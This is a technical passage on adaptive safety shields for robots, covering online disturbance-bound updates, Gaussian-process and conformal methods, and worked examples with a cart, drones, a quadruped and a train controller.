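2. Compare the prediction with the measured state to get the model error.
3. Estimate a new bound from recent errors.
4. Switch to the shield for that bound.

For the last step, a program can recompute the shield, look it up among shields stored for different bounds, or evaluate a formula that contains the bound as a variable.

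The loop always reacts late because an error can be measured only after the robot has acted. The cart has already taken a step on the oil by the time a measurement first reveals it. Until the new bound takes effect, the old one has to leave enough margin to keep the cart safe.

### Bounds from a Gaussian process

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, treat the disturbance as an unknown function of the state and learn it with a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives an estimate $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every state, with smaller deviations near measurements. For a single disturbance, the bound is the interval

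$$\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x) = \big[\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\;\; \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,\big],$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a probability of 95%. A program then solves the game between control and disturbance on a grid, using this interval in each state.

Solving the game can take seconds or minutes, so the robot also uses new data to calculate the probability that the disturbance at its current state still lies in the old interval. Suppose the cart's interval of −1 to +1 m/s² came from an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.51 m/s². New measurements on a slope move the estimate to 0.8 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, so the probability that the disturbance lies in the old interval is now about 75%. If the engineers require 90%, the shield overrides the policy and applies the safest command, even if the cart is well inside its computed safe set.

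This check covers only the current state. Fisac and colleagues also prove that the bound does not have to be correct everywhere. If the cart's safety value is 22.5 cm and the bound is correct in every state with a value of exactly 10 cm, the safe policy can keep the value from ever falling below 10 cm. To fall further, the value would first have to reach 10 cm, where the policy can stop the decline. But checking a whole set of states requires a joint probability, and available numerical methods could efficiently handle only about 25 sample points. The local check takes less computation, but it guarantees, with the calculated probability, only that the safety value does not start to fall at the current state.

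The Gaussian process can also be slow to adjust when its assumptions are wrong. Between full refits, the values of new measurements change the estimate but not the standard deviation, which depends only on where the robot took the measurements. A series of surprising readings therefore shifts the interval without widening it.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on small quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The model had two state variables, height and vertical speed. One quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and learned to follow a vertical path without crashing. In another flight, a fan created a new disturbance. The quadrotor retreated from the disturbed region when it used the online check, but without the check, the same disturbance could drive it into the ground even with a robust shield.

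Later work tried to shorten the delay between updates. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) starts from a conservative safe set and updates it as the robot learns about its dynamics. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) notes that earlier updates were limited to systems of about two dimensions. It speeds up updates by splitting the system into parts, adapting the grid and starting each calculation from the previous solution.

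When a calculation starts from the previous solution, the shield can use intermediate results immediately only if the disturbance bound has fallen. The old values are then too cautious, and each round of an exact calculation raises them towards the new solution. If the bound has risen, the old values are too optimistic, and the shield cannot rely on the new ones until the calculation has finished, although this is when the robot most needs a quick answer.

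*Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain et al., 2025) uses the local mismatch between robot and model to adapt a shield during reinforcement learning. The method starts with an approximate model and assesses the model's errors by their effect on safety, which makes the filter more conservative. The cart, for example, would need more distance if its brakes were weaker than predicted, but not if they were stronger. A TurtleBot 2 learned on hardware with minimal human intervention using this method. This supports using such a shield for real-world training but does not establish how safe the robot would be without supervision.

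### A value network that takes the bound as input

Another way to avoid recomputing the shield is to train one neural network for many bounds. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* does this for a Unitree Go1 quadruped, modelled as a point with a position and a heading. The training data came from exact grid solutions for 1,000 random scenes, each with its own obstacles and disturbance bounds of up to 1 m/s for position and 2 rad/s for heading. The network takes the robot's position and heading, a laser scan of its surroundings and the current bounds, and estimates the safety value.

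The robot estimates the disturbance by predicting its motion over two seconds as if there were no disturbance, then dividing the prediction error by two seconds. It collects these estimates over another two seconds and discards the highest and lowest tenth. The new bound is the size of the average plus two standard deviations.

The hardware tests used five combinations of planner and walking controller, each run ten times per floor condition. For the slippery condition, the researchers covered part of the route with an oil-soaked tarp.

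| Condition | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal floor, no filter | 19 of 50 | 31 | 0 |
| Normal floor, adaptive filter | 47 of 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Slippery floor, no filter | 2 of 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Slippery floor, adaptive filter | 40 of 50 | 9 | 1 |

The study also tested one of these controllers with Agile But Safe, an earlier filter trained for that controller. On the slippery floor, the robot collided in eight of ten runs with the earlier filter and in one of ten with the new one.

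In simulations, the robot collided less often when the filter had the disturbance estimate. With a planner that avoids obstacles, the collision rate over 100 runs fell from 22% to zero. With a planner that heads straight for the goal, it fell from 79% to 8%.

Averaging makes the estimate resistant to sensor noise but slow to respond to changes. Suppose the robot suddenly starts to slide sideways at 0.5 m/s. By the formula above, the bound is about 0.18 m/s after one second and takes just over two seconds to reach 0.5 m/s. By then, a robot walking at 1.5 m/s has covered about 3 m. Brief disturbances can also cancel out. A push that reverses direction every second averages to zero over two seconds, so it would not raise the bound.

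The researchers list this delay as one cause of collisions, along with disturbances above the estimated bound and errors in the network. The estimated bound can also be too high, because communication delays and poor localization can look like large disturbances, and the robot may then stop in a cluttered room. To get through narrow indoor corridors, the researchers removed the network's 0.49 m safety correction and ignored laser readings outside a 90° cone in front of the robot.

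### Wind that changes from place to place

Even a correct estimate of the current disturbance may be unsafe to use as a bound. Suppose a drone above a street measures light wind and switches to the shield for light wind, which allows a fast descent. The wind is stronger between the buildings, and by the time the drone switches to the shield for strong wind, it may already be too low and too fast to recover.

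*From Space to Time* addresses this problem by treating a disturbance that varies over space as one that grows over time. If the current disturbance is $\bar d$ and grows at a rate $\dot d$, the bound after $s$ seconds and the time until it reaches its maximum are

$$|d(s)| \le \min\{d_{\max},\; \bar d + \dot d\, s\}, \qquad t_{\text{return}} = \frac{d_{\max} - \bar d}{\dot d}.$$

Before $t_{\text{return}}$ runs out, the drone must be able to reach a fallback region, such as the open air above the city, where it can stay safe even in the strongest wind. The method, Space2Time, stores safety values for different growth rates and times, so the shield can look up whether the return is still possible.

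For example, suppose the wind's effect on a drone is at most 3 m/s² and changes by at most 0.2 m/s² per metre. If the drone flies at no more than 5 m/s, the effect grows by at most 1 m/s² per second. If the drone now measures an effect of 1 m/s², the effect could reach 3 m/s² in two seconds, so the drone must be able to return within that time. If the filter uses a measured growth rate of 0.25 m/s² per second, it allows eight seconds.

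Always using the maximum rate preserves the worst-case guarantee but heavily restricts the drone. Space2Time normally uses the highest of its recent rate estimates, so the drone is safe only if the wind doesn't start growing faster than that estimate. Even the worst-case version requires known limits on the wind's strength and on how quickly it changes over distance.

The simulations covered 50 flights through random wind fields, each with ten goals. The drone measured the disturbance four times per second and chose commands 40 times per second.

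| Shield | Flights with a violation | Average closest distance to a goal (simulation units) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid solution, current wind assumed constant | 96% | 1.09 |
| Grid solution, strongest wind assumed everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| Grid solution, growing wind | 2% | 0.78 |
| Neural network, current wind assumed constant | 90% | 1.19 |
| Neural network, growing wind | 34% | 1.02 |

The shield that assumed the strongest wind often kept the drone in its initial safe region. Allowing for growth let the drone come closer to its goals with one violation in 50 flights, though this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The neural network lost much of this benefit. Many of its violations occurred outside the windy areas, so they came from errors in the learned safety values rather than the wind model.

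In a hardware test, small Crazyflie drones flew between stacked boxes. The drone with Space2Time stayed safe in all five trials, while the one that assumed constant wind crashed in four of five. The researchers created the disturbances by altering the position data sent to the controller, because real gusts affected the drones too unevenly. The experiment therefore tests the shield's response to changing data but not its ability to measure real wind. Five safe trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

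### Safety proofs with the bound as a variable

A formula can replace stored shields when the robot's dynamics are simple enough. Feng and colleagues prove their train controller safe for every permitted value of the bounds, then insert the latest values while the train runs. In one version, the actual acceleration is $a = \theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. If $\underline\theta$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ an upper bound on $\varphi$, a train that can command a deceleration of $B$ is sure to brake at

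$$\underline\theta\, B - \bar\varphi.$$

Suppose the only initial bounds are that $\theta$ is at least 0.8 and $\varphi$ is at most 0.2 m/s². With $B$ = 4 m/s², the cart has a guaranteed deceleration of 3 m/s² and needs 37.5 cm to stop from 1.5 m/s. Two exact readings at different commands then show that $\theta$ is 0.9 and $\varphi$ is 0.05 m/s². The guaranteed deceleration rises to 3.55 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 31.7 cm. Two readings at the same command would not have been enough, because many pairs of $\theta$ and $\varphi$ would fit them.

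Real readings contain noise, so engineers also specify how the program may combine them. They must prove that each rule for calculating a bound is correct. Every inference from noisy readings uses up part of the total permitted chance of error, and the robot can learn when to use this allowance the same way it learns its driving policy.

The proof requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This holds for the braking formula, since a higher $\underline\theta$ or lower $\bar\varphi$ can only shorten the stopping distance. But the program only tightens bounds on constants. If the train takes on a heavy load and $\theta$ drops below $\underline\theta$, the proof no longer applies.

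For a slope that varies along the track, Feng and colleagues use a local bound that grows as the train moves. If the slope's effect can change by at most $k$ per metre, the bound rises by $kv$ per second at speed $v$. The shield includes this increase when it calculates the stopping distance. Suppose the cart's slope adds at most 0.2 m/s² at its current position and at most 1 m/s² anywhere, and $k$ is 1 m/s² per metre. With only the global limit, the shield must allow 37.5 cm for stopping. Over that distance, the local bound can rise only to 0.575 m/s², so the cart can brake at no less than 3.425 m/s² and needs at most 32.8 cm.

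### Moving the threshold instead of the bound

When a robot acts on camera images through a learned model, engineers may have no useful equation to put a disturbance bound in. The shield can instead adjust its margin based on its recent prediction errors. One method, conformal prediction, uses a high quantile of past errors as the margin for the next prediction. Geng and colleagues used it to enlarge reachable tubes. The method's guarantee requires the past errors and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order.

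One design uses this margin when parameters such as friction or gravity are hidden. A neural network condenses recent transitions into a few numbers that describe the current dynamics. The shield uses these numbers to forecast where each proposed action leads, then widens the forecast by the conformal margin. The theory relates prediction errors to the average rate of unsafe events, a weaker result than a guarantee for each action. Successive errors on a moving robot are not generally exchangeable, since a robot that slipped in the last step is likely to slip in the next.

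*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a version of conformal inference that does not require exchangeability. Its filter predicts the safety value of an action and calculates an updated value after the next observation. The error is the amount by which the prediction was too high. The filter allows the policy's next action only if that action's predicted safety value exceeds a threshold that includes a margin based on past errors.

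After each step, the filter updates the permitted error rate,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\lambda$ the learning rate, and $e_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger margin. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 5%, one excessive error lowers $\alpha_t$ from 5% to 0.25%. If the filter has recorded 99 errors, it has too few to support such a low rate, so it makes the margin infinite and hands control to the backup policy. After three steps without an excessive error, $\alpha_t$ is back at 1% and the margin is finite again.

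The average rate of excessive errors approaches $\alpha$ however the disturbance changes. After $T$ steps, the two differ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

With a starting rate of 5%, this is 2 percentage points after 1,000 steps. At ten steps per second, a long-run rate of 5% still allows an excessive error every two seconds on average. These errors may also cluster near obstacles and be absent for long stretches in open space.

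The rate measures errors against the learned safety value, not real collisions. If the network and its failure detector both miss a glass door, the predicted and updated values stay high and the filter records no error before the crash. Huriot and colleagues describe the guarantee as soft and do not assume that the backup policy is safe. In two simulated environments with a car-like robot, their filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data.

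### When a higher bound puts the robot outside the safe set

A higher bound shrinks the robust safe set, so a robot that was inside the set can end up outside it without moving. Suppose the cart is 40 cm from the wall and moving toward it at 1.5 m/s. With a bound of 1 m/s², the cart needs 37.5 cm to stop and is safe. If the shield then detects oil and raises the bound to 2 m/s², the cart needs 56 cm, and no command meets the new condition.

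Full braking is still the best choice, and it stops the cart in time if the actual error stays below about 1.19 m/s². If the error is 2 m/s², the cart hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. Raising the bound correctly shows the danger, but by then braking can no longer guarantee that the cart stops before the wall.

To avoid this, a shield has to allow for increases in the bound before they happen. The table shows how much distance the cart loses as a result at 1.5 m/s.

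| Assumption about the acceleration error | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Never exceeds 1 m/s² | 37.5 cm |
| Starts at 1 m/s² and grows by 0.5 m/s² per second | 38.6 cm |
| Starts at 1 m/s² and grows by 2 m/s² per second | 43.3 cm |
| Can jump to 2 m/s² at any time | 56.3 cm |

Slow growth in the disturbance adds little restriction because the cart stops in about half a second. If the disturbance could jump, the shield must restrict the cart as much as it would under a fixed bound of 2 m/s², so adaptation gives the cart no extra freedom. An adaptive shield with a worst-case guarantee is therefore most useful when disturbances change slowly compared with the time the robot needs to reach safety. The designs differ in whether they assume such slow change and in what they guarantee.

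| Design | Assumed change in the disturbance | What the guarantee covers | If no command is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues, local check | Fixed function of the state with a limited slope | The current state, with a calculated probability | Applies the command with the best worst-case effect on the safety value |
| *One Filter to Deploy Them All* | Nearly constant over two seconds | Every step, if the bound and network are correct | Accepts a violation of the constraint at a high penalty |
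| *From Space to Time* | Limited change over distance | Every step, if the wind grows no faster than the rate used | Relies on having kept a return to the fallback region possible |
| Feng and colleagues | Constants stay fixed; slopes change gradually | Every step, with a chosen overall probability | Brakes; the proof keeps this safe under its assumptions |
| Huriot and colleagues | No limit | A long-run share of steps, measured by the learned value | Uses the learned backup policy without a safety guarantee |

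*One Filter to Deploy Them All* uses a slack variable so that the program can return a command even when none meets the safety constraint. The program penalizes violations heavily, so it keeps them as small as it can without moving too far from the proposed command. This prevents a software failure but does not make the command safe. In *Rethinking Robot Safety*, Chen (2026) proposes a projection method for humanoids whose many collision constraints cannot all be met at once, and reports robust collision avoidance on a real robot.

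### When lowering the bound is justified

Lowering the bound does not immediately endanger a robot if the new bound is correct. Fisac and colleagues prove that a set of states that is safe under a larger set of disturbances is also safe under a smaller one. The danger comes later, if the robot enters states that are safe only under the lower bound and the larger disturbances then return.

If the cart leaves the ramp and lowers its bound from 1 to 0.3 m/s², it may come within 30.4 cm of the wall at 1.5 m/s. But if it is 32 cm away at that speed when the error returns to 1 m/s², it cannot stop in time. Before lowering the bound, engineers therefore need evidence that the error will stay below 0.3 m/s² for at least as long as the cart needs to return to the old safe set. Here the cart can do so by braking to a stop, which takes 0.4 s. Engineers could get this evidence from a map showing that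 the next ramp is 20 m away, but not from a short series of small errors.

The measurements must also be taken in conditions where the error covered by the bound would show up. An hour of coasting provides no data about a cart's brakes, however small the prediction errors are during that hour. In states without nearby measurements, the reduced bound also depends on an assumed limit on how quickly the error changes.

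An absence of collisions is even weaker evidence. In an empty hall, the cart would not collide even if its error were far above the bound. A shield that intervenes early also keeps the robot away from states where a large error would cause harm, so the margin that engineers want to reduce may be what prevented collisions.

Adaptive thresholds can cause this mistake automatically. With the settings in the earlier example, each step without an excessive error raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.25 percentage points. After about 380 such steps, or 38 seconds at ten steps per second, $\alpha_t$ exceeds 100% and the filter sets its error margin to zero. A robot that spends those seconds in an open hall and then enters a crowded corridor does so with no error margin.
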